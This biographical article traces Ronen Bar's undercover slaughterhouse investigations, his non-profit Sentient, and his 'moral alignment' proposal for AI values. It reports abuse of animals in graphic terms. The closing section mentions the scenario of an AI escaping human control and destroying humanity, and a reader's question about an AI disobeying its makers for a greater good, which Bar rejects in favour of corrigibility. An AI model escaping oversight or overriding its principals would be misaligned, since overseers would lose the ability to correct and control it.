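# Ronen Bar: from undercover animal investigations in Israel to the Moral Alignment Center

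## Undercover in Israeli slaughterhouses, 2012 to 2015

Ronen Bar is an Israeli journalist and animal advocate. He took jobs in slaughterhouses to film inside them, then co-founded and led the animal-rights non-profit Sentient. According to Sentientism's *Ronen Bar* page, he now works on the Moral Alignment Center, which aims to make artificial intelligence good for humans, animals and possible digital minds. He is not the Ronen Bar who headed the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service.

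Bar uses "sentient being" to mean any being that can have experiences, such as pain or pleasure. He associates his work with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Its members often consider how large a problem is, how few people work on it and how much anyone can change it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals and values people intend them to have.

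### From television journalism to hidden cameras

Bar came to animal investigations through journalism. He told Lady Freethinker, an animal-rights news site, that he became an investigative journalist after his army service, learned more about factory farming and wanted to do a story on it, but was turned down because he would have no one to interview. The account rests on his word, and he does not name the outlet or the year. Since animals cannot give statements, a reporter covering their treatment has to show it. Bar's first solution was to go in himself with a concealed camera, and a later one, at Sentient, was to attach the camera to the animal.

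Bar says he founded the investigations team at Anonymous for Animal Rights, an Israeli organisation now known as Animals Now. Reporters in 2012 and 2013 described him as a journalist and an activist in the group, but did not mention who had set up the team. *Legal Protection of Animals in Israel* (Lercier, 2017) notes that the group's films regularly caught the public's attention and that major television channels broadcast several of them.

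### Nineteen days at Adom Adom

In September 2012 Bar, then 29, started work at the Bakar Tnuva slaughterhouse in Beit She'an, in northern Israel. The plant produced meat for Adom Adom, a beef company owned by the food conglomerate Tnuva. He stayed for 19 days and filmed with a hidden camera. On the first day, he said, a manager told him to push an electric prod into the backside of any calf that would not move.

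J-Wire's *Israeli Authorities investigating cruel treatment of Australian animals* (2012) reproduces the full script of the Australian television report that used his material. Workers applied the prods to the cattle's eyes, genitals and anus. When an injured animal refused to walk, they dragged it by a front leg behind a forklift while managers looked on. After the cattle's throats were cut, nobody tested their reflexes to check that they had lost consciousness, and workers moved them as they bled. Bidda Jones, chief scientist of the animal-welfare charity RSPCA Australia, said that an animal still conscious at that stage is already in pain and that any handling adds to it.

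Bar said he had filmed an ordinary working day. "These are the regular procedures," he told the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. The criminal case later supported his account. Prosecutors alleged that the manager of the slaughter line had handed out the prods himself and that he and his deputy had set the plant's policy for moving animals.

Bar's undercover job required him to take part in the cruelty he was there to document. In the Australian Jewish News article *Slaughterhouse confesses to wrongdoing*, he said that managers expected workers to be cruel and had told him a few times to drag a sheep by one leg from the truck to the pen. "Unfortunately I had to do it," he said. Prosecutors later treated moving sheep this way as abuse.

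He also told the newspaper that the worst thing he had seen, which the film did not show, was senior staff gripping a calf by its eye sockets. The later indictment charged the line manager's deputy with exactly this. The charge may well have rested on Bar's own testimony, so it is weaker than independent proof, but state prosecutors found the account solid enough to bring to court.

The film aired on Thursday 6 December 2012 on *Kolbotek*, a consumer-investigation programme on Israel's Channel 2. Green Prophet's *Israel’s Cruel Meat Industry Exposed by Watchdog TV Show* reports that the plant manager denied any abuse on air, and that Adom Adom's managing director said such things did not happen at the slaughterhouse. Within a week, a spokeswoman condemned "rude, sadistic behaviour" at the plant.

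The ABC's current-affairs programme *7.30* showed the material the following week, because Israel buys live cattle from Australia. Bar said that most of the animals he filmed were Australian and that some wore ear tags marked AUS. The ABC could not confirm this from the pictures, though a senior official in Australia's agriculture department called it "a reasonable expectation". An audit of the plant was more awkward for the Australian government. After an earlier scandal over cattle in Indonesia, Australia had begun requiring exporters to have foreign slaughterhouses inspected. An auditor visited Bakar Tnuva in July 2012, two months before Bar, and found only one fault, a rusty gate that made too much noise. The plant passed after staff greased the gate.

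RSPCA Australia's *Live export auditing system fails Australian animals* reports that the Australian department's inquiry found in 2013 that no exporter had broken the new rules, because Bar had filmed before the first consignment under them. The charity objected that nobody had explained how the plant could have passed an audit.

### The police, the company and the High Court

Udasin's *300 protest Tnuva, call for CEO's resignation* reports that the Environmental Protection Ministry and police in Beit She'an opened a criminal investigation on the weekend after the broadcast, and that about 300 people protested in Tel Aviv on the Monday. Police seized prods, rods and ropes and questioned staff. The environment minister, Gilad Erdan, used the affair to argue that animal protection should not stay with the Agriculture Ministry, which in his view served the food industry first. Green Prophet's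 *Israel's Animal Abuse Story in Tnuva Meat Plant Causes Furor* quotes him at length.

The company said it had suspended the contract workers, installed security cameras, begun retraining its staff and brought in Australian trainers. Accounts differ on whether the plant manager resigned or was fired. The company's spokeswoman said in December 2012 that he had resigned, but when prosecutors filed charges, Tnuva listed "dismissing the factory's manager" among the steps it had taken. Bar also says the manager was fired. No court document settles the matter.

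Anonymous and a second organisation, Let the Animals Live, petitioned the High Court of Justice to close the plant. Globes' *High Court appalled by criminal Tnuva abattoir butchery* (4 April 2013) quotes the judges as saying, "This film is appalling. It cannot be ignored." They gave the State Prosecutor 30 days to report on the criminal investigation. In its filings for the hearing, the ministry admitted that before the broadcast Israel had no procedures for handling animals in slaughterhouses or preventing their abuse, and that it had written none in the months since. Nadav Galon, the head of the state Veterinary Services, had concluded that the veterinarians who supervised the plant had failed in their legal and professional duties, but he left them in their posts.

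### What the law forbids, and whom the courts convicted

Israel's main animal-protection law dates from 1994 and covers all vertebrates except humans, including all the usual farmed animals. Its central clause reads, in Lercier's translation, "no person shall torture, treat cruelly or in any way abuse any animal". The law exempts killing for food.

The fullest account of how the courts apply it is the lawyer Yossi Wolfson's Hebrew article *אין דין זוגלובק כדין זיאדנה* (2022), roughly "there is one law for Soglowek and another for Ziadna". Wolfson formerly worked for Let the Animals Live and discloses that he was involved in many of the cases he discusses, but he documents them from court files. The Supreme Court set the test for abuse in 1997, in a case about a man who wrestled an alligator for tourists. Abuse means causing an animal suffering without justification, and anything above very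 slight discomfort counts as suffering. Suffering is unjustified if its purpose is improper, a gentler method would do, or the harm outweighs the benefit. To be convicted of a crime, a person must also have known what he was doing, but he need not have wanted to be cruel.

Bar has said that enforcing the law would shut down all of Israel's meat industries. This is an overstatement, because the law exempts slaughter, but it has some basis. In 2003 the Supreme Court ended the force-feeding of geese, reasoning that farming needs do not automatically outweigh an animal's suffering.

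Prosecutors charged the line manager at Adom Adom, his deputy and two contract workers, apparently in September 2013, judging by the court's case number. Erlichman's *Charges filed against Adom Adom slaughterhouse workers* lists the allegations, which included shocking calves that were unable to stand and, in the deputy's case, putting out a cigarette on a calf's foot. Hartman's *Beit She’an slaughterhouse workers indicted for animal cruelty* adds that one contract worker allegedly punched animals in the stomach. Prosecutors did not charge the plant manager or the company, and Anonymous complained that they were treating the meat corporations too leniently. The animal groups filed an objection, but Wolfson writes that it received no answer.

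The contract workers made plea bargains and got two and three months of community service. The two junior managers went to trial. Galon, the most senior official among the prosecution's witnesses, testified that dragging sheep by the legs was unreasonable and unnecessary but "not necessarily" abuse. In November 2018 the court therefore acquitted the managers over the sheep, but it convicted them over the calves and sentenced them to six months, which they could serve as community service. They appealed, and in February 2021 the Nazareth District Court remarked that the lower court had done them a favour by acquitting them over the sheep, and called the dragging brutal and cruel.

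At least two convictions preceded the one Bar calls "the first conviction ever of farmed animal abuse in Israel". In January 2012, months before he entered the plant, a Haifa court convicted the Ramit turkey hatchery and fined it 60,000 shekels after its workers sealed live chicks in plastic bags and threw them into a rubbish container. Wolfson also cites a 2005 judgment, which included a conviction for abuse, against young men who stole calves from a kibbutz and slaughtered them. Because the Ramit conviction was of the company itself, it also contradicts Bar's remark that no company in Israel has had a criminal conviction for such abuse. Narrower versions of both claims may be true. Among the undercover slaughterhouse investigations that Wolfson reviews, the one at Adom Adom is the earliest to end in convictions, and none has led to the conviction of a slaughterhouse company.

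Civil lawyers obtained more from Tnuva than prosecutors did. Consumers brought class actions, and Tnuva said in a court filing opposing them that the slaughter of farm animals "would horrify most meat-eating consumers". The Forward's *The Truth Behind Tnuva* called this statement stunningly candid. The company settled in 2015 for more than 4.8 million shekels, of which 2.7 million went to animal-protection organisations.

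### The Soglowek poultry plant

Bar has mentioned working undercover in a chicken slaughterhouse without naming it. The Forward's *Shocking Animal Abuse at Israeli Kosher Slaughterhouse* identifies it as the Soglowek Foods plant near Nahariya, where he spent several months for an investigation that *Kolbotek* broadcast on Channel 10 in 2013. He blamed most of the suffering on the equipment. A machine tilted the transport cages to empty them, "just like unloading gravel", and slammed birds whose legs or heads were caught in the bars. Green Prophet's *See Severe Animal Abuse at Israel’s Largest Kosher Poultry Slaughterhouse* adds that birds waited in the cages for up to 19 hours without food or water. Soglowek's chief executive apologised.

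The evidence was better than at Adom Adom in one respect, because the police also obtained the plant's vehicle logs and footage from its own cameras. Prosecutors still closed the file. One reason they gave was that the police had never received the name of a person who had helped the main investigator, which they thought made it hard to rely on the videos. Wolfson answers that courts have convicted people of abusing dogs and cats on weaker film evidence. In June 2020 the High Court advised the animal groups to withdraw their petition against the decision. Two weeks earlier, another court had sentenced Sahar Ziadna, a poor young man from the Bedouin town of Rahat, to ten months in prison. His case, which Wolfson's title refers to, centred on his killing four chicks in a rage.

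Animals Now investigated Soglowek a second time in 2015, and the Australian group Animals Australia filmed at the Dabbah slaughterhouse that year. Neither investigation has a documented link to Bar.

### Bar's prediction

In December 2012, as Tnuva announced cameras and training courses, Bar told Australian Jewish News that he did not expect these measures to have "a big or serious impact". He also thought the plant was no worse than other Israeli slaughterhouses. The Israeli embassy in Canberra, however, described the abuse as the work of a few people at one business and in no way typical.

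Bar was right on that second point. At Dabbah in 2015, workers used prods on animals' faces and dragged sheep by the legs. After footage emerged from another Israeli plant with Australian approval, RSPCA Australia pointed out that this was the second such case in two years. At a Haifa slaughterhouse in 2017, a worker struck one trapped calf more than forty times. No later investigation of the Beit She'an plant is on record, so the prediction about handling there remains untested.

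The law did change. In June 2015 a ministerial committee approved amendments that gave an animal's owner a positive duty to look after it and prevent its abuse, and gave company officers a duty to supervise. VegNews' *Israel Criminalizes Animal Cruelty and Closes Slaughterhouse* (2015) says the amendments made it possible to prosecute companies, but companies were already liable, as the Ramit case had shown. Wolfson describes the owner's duty as a lesson of Adom Adom, whose chief executive had told investigators that he was not really involved in the holding yard and had expected the plant manager to see to it. Under the new section, the company would no longer be able to rely on that defence.

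Yet prosecutors declined to use it in the Haifa case, saying nobody had proved that the owners knew of the beatings. Government veterinarians had, however, warned the management about violations. The prosecutors closed the file, as the Agriculture Ministry had closed the one on Dabbah. *אכיפת עבירות פגיעה בבעלי חיים* (Gutreich, 2020), a research paper for Israel's parliament, the Knesset, counts 1,982 police files on animal abuse between 2015 and June 2020, of which the authorities had shelved about 82 per cent. Wolfson collected 102 prosecutions from 2004 onwards. Where he could identify the species, 63 per cent concerned a dog or a cat. Only three concerned chickens, although Israeli hatcheries sold 239 million chicks in 2019.

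The gap the ministry had admitted to the High Court was only partly closed. By 2015 the Veterinary Services had a written procedure for slaughterhouses that required, among other things, a 30-second wait and a reflex check after the cut. Formal regulations on the welfare of livestock in slaughterhouses were still in preparation in October 2020, nearly eight years after the broadcast.

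## Sentient, its cameras and the case for telling individual animals' stories

By the time an Israeli court convicted the two junior managers from Adom Adom in November 2018, Bar had co-founded the non-profit Sentient. *SENTIENT*, its entry on the donation site IsraelGives, dates the organisation to early 2017 and credits "a group of activists" from fields such as journalism, technology and psychology, but names none of them. Press coverage in 2019 called Bar the founder, but his own profiles say co-founder, which fits the IsraelGives entry better. Sentientism says he has "founded and relaunched several non-profits", but names only Sentient and his current AI project.

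The date he stepped down is also unclear. In August 2024 he wrote that he managed Sentient and that it was looking for a chief executive. His later profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes him as "co-founder and former CEO".

### A non-profit for other activists

Sentient calls itself a "meta-organization", meaning it runs its own investigations and also makes tools and collects know-how for other activists. Bar uses the word "communitize" for this, and explains it on the funding site Manifund as sharing knowledge in "a structured, lasting manner". In an undated appeal for $20,000, Sentient said it had spent two years supporting a network of more than 200 investigators, mainly in Europe, and wanted to expand into Asia. The money would help pay a project manager, Idan, who assisted investigators daily and had played "a crucial role" in creating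 the group's animal-mounted camera. Sentient also produced an "Alien Dictionary", which describes life on Earth as a journalist from another planet might see it.

In its profile on Idealist, a non-profit jobs site, Sentient says people watched its videos for more than 100 million minutes in 2022 and 2023. It does not break this figure down by platform or say how many people watched.

Bar has credited "our investigations" with class actions, a change in the law, temporary closures of slaughterhouses and lower consumption of big meat brands. The convictions and the class actions he mentions came from the Adom Adom case, more than four years before Sentient existed. No comparable result has a documented link to Sentient's own filming.

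### Backpackers on Australian cattle stations

Sentient's best-documented investigation covered four cattle stations in the Australian outback. Bugga (2019), in *Breaking Investigation Reveals Cows Starved, Beaten, and Shot at Australian Farms*, reports that the investigators worked there as backpackers in exchange for food and a bed. Bar was one of them and filmed at the stations. In 2012, he had filmed cattle at the end of the journey from Australia to Israel. According to Balsam (2019), in *Israeli activist group Sentient uncovers abuse at Australian farms*, the farms sent Israel frozen meat as well as live animals.

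The footage showed workers kicking and punching cattle. At one station the person responsible for animal welfare kicked a calf in the face. The stations left calves whose mothers had died to starve slowly, because they considered them worthless. A worker shot one cow five times, and she died more than an hour later, after he had switched to a more powerful gun. Another worker said that a vet's visit cost more than the animal was worth. Bar said the job had changed his fellow backpackers, who had "turned off their compassion" and come to accept cruelty as part of life.

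Some of the worst scenes showed legal practices. RSPCA Australia responded to broadcast footage from Western Australian stations that closely matches Sentient's, though its statement does not name the investigators. It said such stations could legally dehorn cattle up to a year old without pain relief. The national welfare standards that ministers endorsed in 2016 also allowed this, and only South Australia had made them binding. The RSPCA wanted pain relief to be compulsory. The cattle industry had promised to use it in all cases by 2025.

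Bar's 2023 biography for the International Animal Rights Conference also lists investigations in Paraguay, without details.

### Camera on Animal

In June 2023 Sentient announced a method that needs no investigator inside the slaughterhouse. Activists glue a small, camouflaged, disposable camera to the back of an animal that is about to go to slaughter, and the camera streams video and sound over the mobile network to their phones. *New Investigative Technique Transforms "Food" Animals Into Investigators* (Moss, 2023) reports that the first cameras captured dozens of hours of footage of bulls, pigs and sheep in Israel. In one scene a pig pushed through the others in a trailer to reach the air and sunlight at the slats. In another, workers repeatedly shocked a bull in the anus because he would not move forward. Bar had filmed workers doing the same thing in 2012.

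Bar's main example is a young bull with ear tag number 4702, called Tomer in the interview with Lady Freethinker and Tom in Bar's later writing. His tag showed he had come from Portugal a few months earlier. Bar followed him for seven hours. On the two-level truck, dung fell from the upper deck onto the cattle below. Tomer swung his tail and brushed his back, sometimes covering the lens. At the slaughterhouse he touched his head to a calf with a broken horn. He stayed silent in the pens as other animals bellowed, and in the slaughter line he kept looking back. Then the calf in front of him panicked, turned round in the narrow passage and climbed on top of him. Workers slaughtered them both about 13 minutes later.

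Very little of this would appear in a conventional exposé. An undercover worker films whatever happens near his post, and his best footage usually shows someone breaking the rules. Camera on Animal follows one individual, including on the truck, where an investigator working in the plant would not be. It also means the investigator doesn't have to take part in handling the animals, as Bar did when he dragged a sheep by the leg. In his conference talk *Camera On Animal*, Bar (2023) presented it as a method "that anyone can do", although someone still has to get close enough to an animal to attach the camera.

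The method also has drawbacks. A camera on an animal's back shows more of the surroundings than of the animal, so when Bar describes Tomer as curious and self-assured, he is interpreting a few movements. Unlike a camera, a human investigator can testify about what the film missed. Prosecutors doubted the Soglowek videos because of one unnamed helper, and they might well raise similar doubts about footage from a camera with no operator present. Bar told Lady Freethinker that the technology had exposed cruelty that led to convictions, but the only convictions on record from his work followed from footage he shot in 2012 with a camera he carried himself.

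Every animal that wears a camera gets a name. Sentient also offers activists earrings modelled on livestock tags, with an animal's number on one side and its name on the other. The earrings are meant to prompt questions, so that the wearer can tell people about the animal and the industry.

In about June 2023, Sentient launched a Kickstarter crowdfunding campaign called SoulScope to pay for more cameras. According to Moss, it was meant to fund cameras for 100 animals and to tell their individual stories. There is no record of how much it raised or whether Sentient ever used the 100 cameras.

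### The argument for individual stories

Bar explained the thinking behind these projects on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 August 2024. He traced it to the rejection of his story on farmed animals, and now said that a journalism teacher had rejected it about 15 years earlier. He later made television reports about facilities, industries and practices, and came to think that the whole animal movement had the same focus. He wrote that, apart from sanctuaries, it was "almost a story-less movement".

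Bar bases his argument on the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to help one named individual more readily than an anonymous group. Large numbers move people less than they should, so advocates who talk only about billions of animals lose much of their audience. Bar thinks their vocabulary makes this worse. Activists say that the meat industry causes deforestation, but almost never that it kills monkeys and squirrels. When he lectures about the trillions of wild animals he believes people kill each year, he asks the audience for the story of just one. Only one person has ever had an answer, a woman who knew of a bird that a hunter had shot and someone had rescued.

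Bar says a story shows an individual changing over time, so he advises activists to visit the same animal repeatedly. They might meet a dairy calf called Kylie and find two holes in her head on the third visit. They could then explain that farmers put caustic paste on calves' horn buds to stop the horns growing. A campaign against a chocolate brand might say "Milka wants to kill Kylie" instead of accusing the company of abusing animals. Bar stresses that this example is hypothetical.

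He lists three objections. People may see the stories as anthropomorphism, there is often little to know about an animal that has lived in fear and under stress, and a focus on one individual may hide the scale of the problem. He calls these objections valid but says only that the advantages outweigh them, without answering each one. He also admits that his preferred approach, combining a face with statistics, rests on an "unchecked assumption".

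### What the experiments found

The closest support for Bar's view comes from *Giving farm animals a name and a face* (Cohen Ben-Arye and Halali, 2024). The two psychologists, from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tested whether the effect works on people who eat meat and so have a stake in the slaughter. Participants read about either a runaway calf called Lucky, with a photograph, or several runaway calves without names or pictures.

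Cohen Ben-Arye and Halali (2023) report the results in a conference poster. In the first experiment, which used a hypothetical petition, the stated likelihood of signing was 58.1 per cent for Lucky and 43.7 per cent for the anonymous calves. In the second, which used a real petition, 26 per cent signed for Lucky and 13.3 per cent for the others. But Lucky differed from the other calves in being both identified and alone, so the third experiment separated these two factors and asked for real donations.

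| | Share who donated | Average donation |
|---|---|---|
| Group, unidentified | 65.0% | $0.40 |
| Group, identified | 65.8% | $0.41 |
| Single calf, unidentified | 65.1% | $0.48 |
| Single calf, identified | 75.9% | $0.63 |

Identifying a whole group made almost no difference. If the result holds, a campaign like SoulScope would have to present its hundred animals one at a time.

Other studies make that result look less certain. *Increasing Donations Through Appeal Types, Exposure, And Donor Characteristics* describes an experiment with 2,630 people by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal charities. It compared a named animal ("This is Susie"), a statistic about 10 billion farmed animals, the two together, and no descriptive text. Participants could donate any part of a 50-cent bonus, and the four appeals raised about the same amount. The combined appeal, which is close to the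 recipe Bar had not checked, did no better than the one with no descriptive text. One possible reason for the difference is that donations for Lucky were to save Lucky, while Susie only illustrated an appeal for a general animal-welfare charity.

Two recent attempts to replicate the effect with human victims also failed. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a well-known 2005 experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no support for the effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2024 repeat of a classic 2007 study found an effect size of zero. However, *Study shows naming farm animals reduces preschoolers' desire to eat them* (2024) reports that researchers at SWPS University in Poland found that giving a farm animal a name and individual qualities made preschoolers more inclined to befriend it than to eat it. Bar's argument treats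 the effect as settled, although large recent studies have failed to find it.

A researcher who co-wrote the Lucky study welcomed Bar's post in a reply but added some cautions. Some people, the researcher wrote, care only about the named animal and never extend their concern to others in the same position. The researcher gave the example of calf 269, an Israeli calf whose number activists had turned into an emblem. The researcher also cited evidence that a single victim draws larger donations from less analytical people but makes no difference to more analytical ones, and suggested this might explain why a movement full of analytical people underrates stories. The reply added that a name alone may not be enough, since advocates often attach one to a description that would fit any dairy cow, when they should know the animal as well as people know their pets.

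In *Giving Lucky a Name and a Face*, an interview about the research, Cohen Ben-Arye acknowledges that the research relied on online questionnaires. The samples also contained a surprisingly large share of vegetarians and vegans for a study about meat-eaters. Cohen Ben-Arye thinks future studies should measure what people buy and include chickens and fish, which people eat in larger numbers. As an effective altruist, Cohen Ben-Arye at first found it "almost painful" to watch people fall for such biases, but now thinks advocates do better to work with the biases.

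### A shared knowledge hub

In 2023, Bar told Lady Freethinker that activists were still sharing information as if it were the 1990s. On 31 January 2024, he proposed fixing this with a central knowledge hub for the whole animal movement. He imagined a newcomer in the Philippines who wants to help but finds only scattered websites, and an experienced campaigner against pig farming who cannot easily learn what has worked in other countries. Much of what activists know never reaches the internet. Bar's example was a stunt from about 2011, when he slipped letters written as if by a battery hen into supermarket egg cartons. He wrote that nobody could learn from it, whether it was a good idea or a stupid one.

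The hub, which Bar provisionally called AnimaList, would combine a searchable database, group chats and a news feed whose algorithm users could change. Anyone could read it without signing in, and it would record failures as well as successes. Other sites could keep their own pages but draw on the same data, so nobody would have to update several overlapping lists. Bar wanted Impactful Animal Advocacy, an existing online community, to host the hub.

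Bar himself asked why anyone should build a database if AI could soon find and organise everything online. He answered that people first have to write their knowledge down, and that a shared system would encourage them to do so. He was less sure that they would use it. He had little experience of building such systems, expected sorting and tagging to be a lot of work, and worried that a hub could become a new place for infighting. A commenter from Faunalytics replied that its research library already had many of the features. The library covered only part of the plan, because Bar also wanted the hub to hold contacts, ideas and practical experience. No working version of AnimaList is on record, but Hive, a community for farmed-animal advocates, has since said it is building a "digital home" for the movement, for much the same reasons.

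### Choosing what to work on

Bar told Lady Freethinker that activists should not choose their work based on feeling alone. He recommended effective altruism's three criteria of scale, neglectedness and tractability.

Bar's own projects do unevenly on these tests. If he is right that few advocates tell individual stories, the approach is neglected. Whether it is tractable depends on the disputed experiments. The case is weaker on scale, because Sentient put its cameras on bulls, pigs and sheep, while people kill far more chickens and fish. Bar left open whether groups that campaign against battery cages or the treatment of pigs should give storytelling priority.

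Bar has also worked on alternative proteins, foods such as plant-based meat that are meant to replace animal products. This approach depends less on sympathy, since shoppers can switch for taste or price. In January 2024, Bar listed promoting these foods among his main activities. According to Sentientism, he was a venture partner at Lever VC, a fund that invests in young alternative-protein companies. Neither source gives dates for the role or names a company he helped finance.

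## The move into AI and the argument for moral alignment, 2023 to March 2025

The first record of Bar's interest in AI is a forum post from 23 June 2023, *OpenAI's grant program for democratic process for deciding* (2023). It linked to *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), in which OpenAI's non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically which rules AI systems should follow. Applications closed the next day. Bar asked whether anyone had thought of applying and called it "an important opportunity to help animals". He added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was "an ideological vegetarian". Nobody commented, and there is no record that Bar applied.

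Bar wrote little about AI for the next year and a half. In January 2024 he proposed a knowledge hub for animal advocates and mentioned the "AI revolution" as one reason he could not predict what it would need. In August 2024 he wrote about animal storytelling. *Vipassana and Effective Altruism*, posted on 18 September 2024, is about meditation and does not mention AI. He was still writing as a member of Sentient at the time.

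By February 2025 Bar had a new subject, which he called "moral alignment". At EA Global, an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, he described it to a blogger who had long written about AI. He also went to a San Francisco conference held by AI for Animals, a group that brings together people interested in AI and animal welfare. On 26 March 2025 he published an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing for moral alignment, which he called the most important goal of our generation in the title. The essay's score of 136 points is the highest in a list of his forum posts that runs to July 2025, and it has 32 comments.

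### Bar's reasons

Bar has not named an event that made him change course. A month after the essay, he gave some general reasons on a podcast about sentientism, a worldview that its supporters sum up as "evidence, reason and compassion for all sentient beings". According to the show notes, Sentientism's *The story of our species needs to be re-written in the AI* (2025), he said that people in AI did not ask "What is good?" often enough, though he thought the question was on the minds of some prominent figures, including Altman. He also said that powerful AI forces people to ask again what is real, what matters and who matters.

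In the essay, Bar argued that the issue was urgent because artificial general intelligence, AI able to do most mental work as well as people, might arrive within five to ten years. He feared "value lock-in", in which the values of the first very powerful systems become impossible to change. He also had hope, writing that humanity had been a poor steward of the Earth and that AI offered "a second chance".

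### Whose values?

Bar opens the essay with a remark by Altman, who divided the problem of alignment in two. The first part is getting an AI system to follow any values at all. The second is the question "to whose values do you align the system", which Altman thought might be harder. Bar called work on the second part moral alignment. In his view, alignment researchers concentrate on keeping AI controllable and corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or change its goals, and often ignore what it will do to other sentient beings.

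In the essay, Bar defines moral alignment as the field concerned with the values people give AI, but he also describes it as a movement to make AI good for all sentient beings. When a reader pointed out that this confused the field's question with his own answer, Bar agreed that he had not been clear. He replied that moral alignment is the field that asks which values are right, and that people within it may disagree. His own answer is sentientism, and he calls an AI with those values "sentient-centric". Such an AI would give weight to every being that can feel, but it would not have to feel anything itself.

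Bar then argues that human values are dangerous to copy. Effective altruists plan to align AI with human values in the hope of preventing existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or future, and "s-risks", which involve suffering on a vast scale. But people acting on human values have already committed genocide, kept slaves, damaged the climate, destroyed wild animals and built factory farms. For most sentient beings on Earth, he writes, human intelligence is already a misaligned superintelligence, and humans are now trying to build a stronger one.

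This argument works only if "human values" means the values people act on. Later in the essay, Bar uses the term differently, saying that people's stated values are often better than their behaviour and that AI should follow the stated ones. He went further in a reply to a reader, writing that if people agree they want an AI that cares about everyone who feels, ordinary alignment and sentient-centric alignment are the same. He therefore objects more to copying human conduct than to human values themselves, which led to both slavery and its abolition.

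### What a sentient-centric AI would do

Bar expects the values of AI systems to matter in practical decisions, such as how to plan cities or develop alternative proteins, as companies and governments rely more on AI. He cites precision livestock farming, which uses AI to run factory farms more efficiently, as a possible harm, though he concedes that it might also slightly improve the animals' welfare. He welcomes the use of AI to study animal communication if it helps people to help animals.

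Bar does not say how a sentient-centric AI should weigh one being's interests against another's, though working this out is the first item on his list of possible projects. In reply to readers, he described an AI that would accept, to an extent, that civilisation now depends on harming animals, and would patiently help people change this. He hoped that technology would reduce the conflict by creating abundance. One reader, who said they would inflict almost unlimited suffering on shrimp to save one human life, objected that AI might just as well discover new ways to make people happier at animals' expense. Bar agreed that this was a danger, but he gave no rule for weighing the interests of shrimp against those of people. Without such a rule, an engineer could not tell whether a given model was sentient-centric.

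### One field for humans, animals and digital minds

Bar wants people who work on AI for humans, for animals and for digital minds to see themselves as one field. He argues that they would share a goal and could pass on what they learn from dealing with AI companies and regulators. He says some research questions also concern all of them, such as whether an AI that had feelings would behave more ethically than one that acted the same way but felt nothing. He admits that other work would stay separate, since a test for consciousness in AI reveals little about insects.

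Bar also sees a political advantage in moral alignment. Animal advocates usually ask people to change what they eat, while advocates of moral alignment ask only what values people want AI to have. He thinks far more people could agree on that. One reader suggested that Bar run an introductory course on the whole field, which could attract people who doubted either animal rights or AI sentience.

The essay's short-term goals include research, events, an ethical pledge for people who work in AI, and benchmarks to score how models treat each group. Over the long term, Bar proposes tracking how much AI companies spend on sentient-centric AI, how many researchers cite work on more ethical models, and what share of the market such standards cover. Most of his proposed measures count money or attention. Only one, the effectiveness of regulation in benefiting non-humans, comes close to measuring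 whether animals are better off.

### How neglected is the field?

Bar estimated that the organisations working on AI for non-humans had a combined budget of $4–5 million a year. He had found no official figures, so he relied on conversations with people in the field. He compared this with a figure of just over $100 million for AI safety spending in 2024, taken from a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. By these figures, AI safety received 20 to 25 times as much.

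The ratio is rough because the AI safety figure covers only the major funds and the non-human figure leaves out academic research, which Bar thought would raise it somewhat but not by a lot. The $4–5 million also covers only groups working for non-humans, although his definition of moral alignment includes humans. Work on fairness in AI, for example, would count under his long-term goals, but he did not estimate what anyone spends on it. The figures support his claim that animals and digital minds get little money, but they cannot show how neglected the whole field is.

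### Should safety come first?

Bar says the objection he hears most often is that everyone should work on safety first, because an AI's intended values won't matter if it escapes human control and destroys humanity. He answers that moral alignment has far less funding than safety and need not compete for the same donors. One reader supported this by citing Polaris Ventures, a funder that, as far as the reader knew, was interested in s-risks but did not fund more traditional AI safety. Bar also notes that some experts think safety research can do harm by making AI more powerful, and suggests that moral alignment may avoid this problem.

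None of this shows that the next dollar does more good in moral alignment than in safety, because a neglected cause can still be less urgent. Bar's better reply is that if the values of early systems persist, people who solve control first and turn to ethics afterwards may be too late. Bar also agreed with another reader that the two problems cannot be separated, because some approaches to safety would rule out some sets of values.

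He also argues that concern for animals could protect people, because an AI that gives less weight to less intelligent beings might build systems more intelligent than itself and then have no reason to care about humans. But a company could train an AI to care about humans in particular, without teaching it any general rule about intelligence. Bar also suggests that a superintelligence might value humans for having cared about digital minds in advance, but this is a guess about the psychology of something that does not yet exist.

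### Disagreement and obedience

Several readers doubted that anyone could align AI with morality when people do not agree on what is moral. Bar replied that companies were already putting values into their models without waiting for agreement. He said the models' values were closer to those of the median person in San Francisco than to those of the median person worldwide, and gave their friendliness to LGBTQ people as an example.

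Bar is right that disagreement does not produce neutral AI, but this does not show why sentientists should be the ones to choose its values. He describes the field as a search for "the true moral values", and one reader asked whether that made sense if there were no moral facts. Bar answered that people's deeds differ from their stated values, which is a different point. He also claimed that most people care about animals and would want AI to care about them too, but he cited no survey. Another reader doubted this claim because people continue to kill so many animals.

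A reader named Jason reminded Bar of the public backlash against AI models that seemed too "woke", and wondered whether a model that cared about animals would provoke another. Bar called the risk significant. He proposed aiming for gradual change and presenting the movement as one of stewardship rather than veganism.

One reader asked why companies would build a system that could disobey them for the sake of a greater good they might not believe in. Bar replied that he wanted AI to remain corrigible, not to betray its makers. He wanted to persuade company leaders and regulators to choose sentientist values by arguing that these values are right, that the public would demand them and that they would keep humans safe.

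This removes the threat of rebellion but weakens the protection for animals, because a company that can change its model's values can also remove the model's concern for animals when that concern becomes expensive. Bar does not say what a sentient-centric AI should do when its owner is a meat producer who wants to fit more chickens into a shed. Like corrigibility, his fear of lock-in counts against fixing any values permanently, including his own.

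### An older idea with a new name

The blogger who met Bar in February was embarrassed not to have thought of moral alignment before. In years of thinking about AI, the blogger had assumed that human-aligned AI would benefit animals because humans care about them. After hearing Bar's idea, the blogger pictured an AI that served people well but ignored factory-farmed animals, shrimp and insects because most people ignore them.

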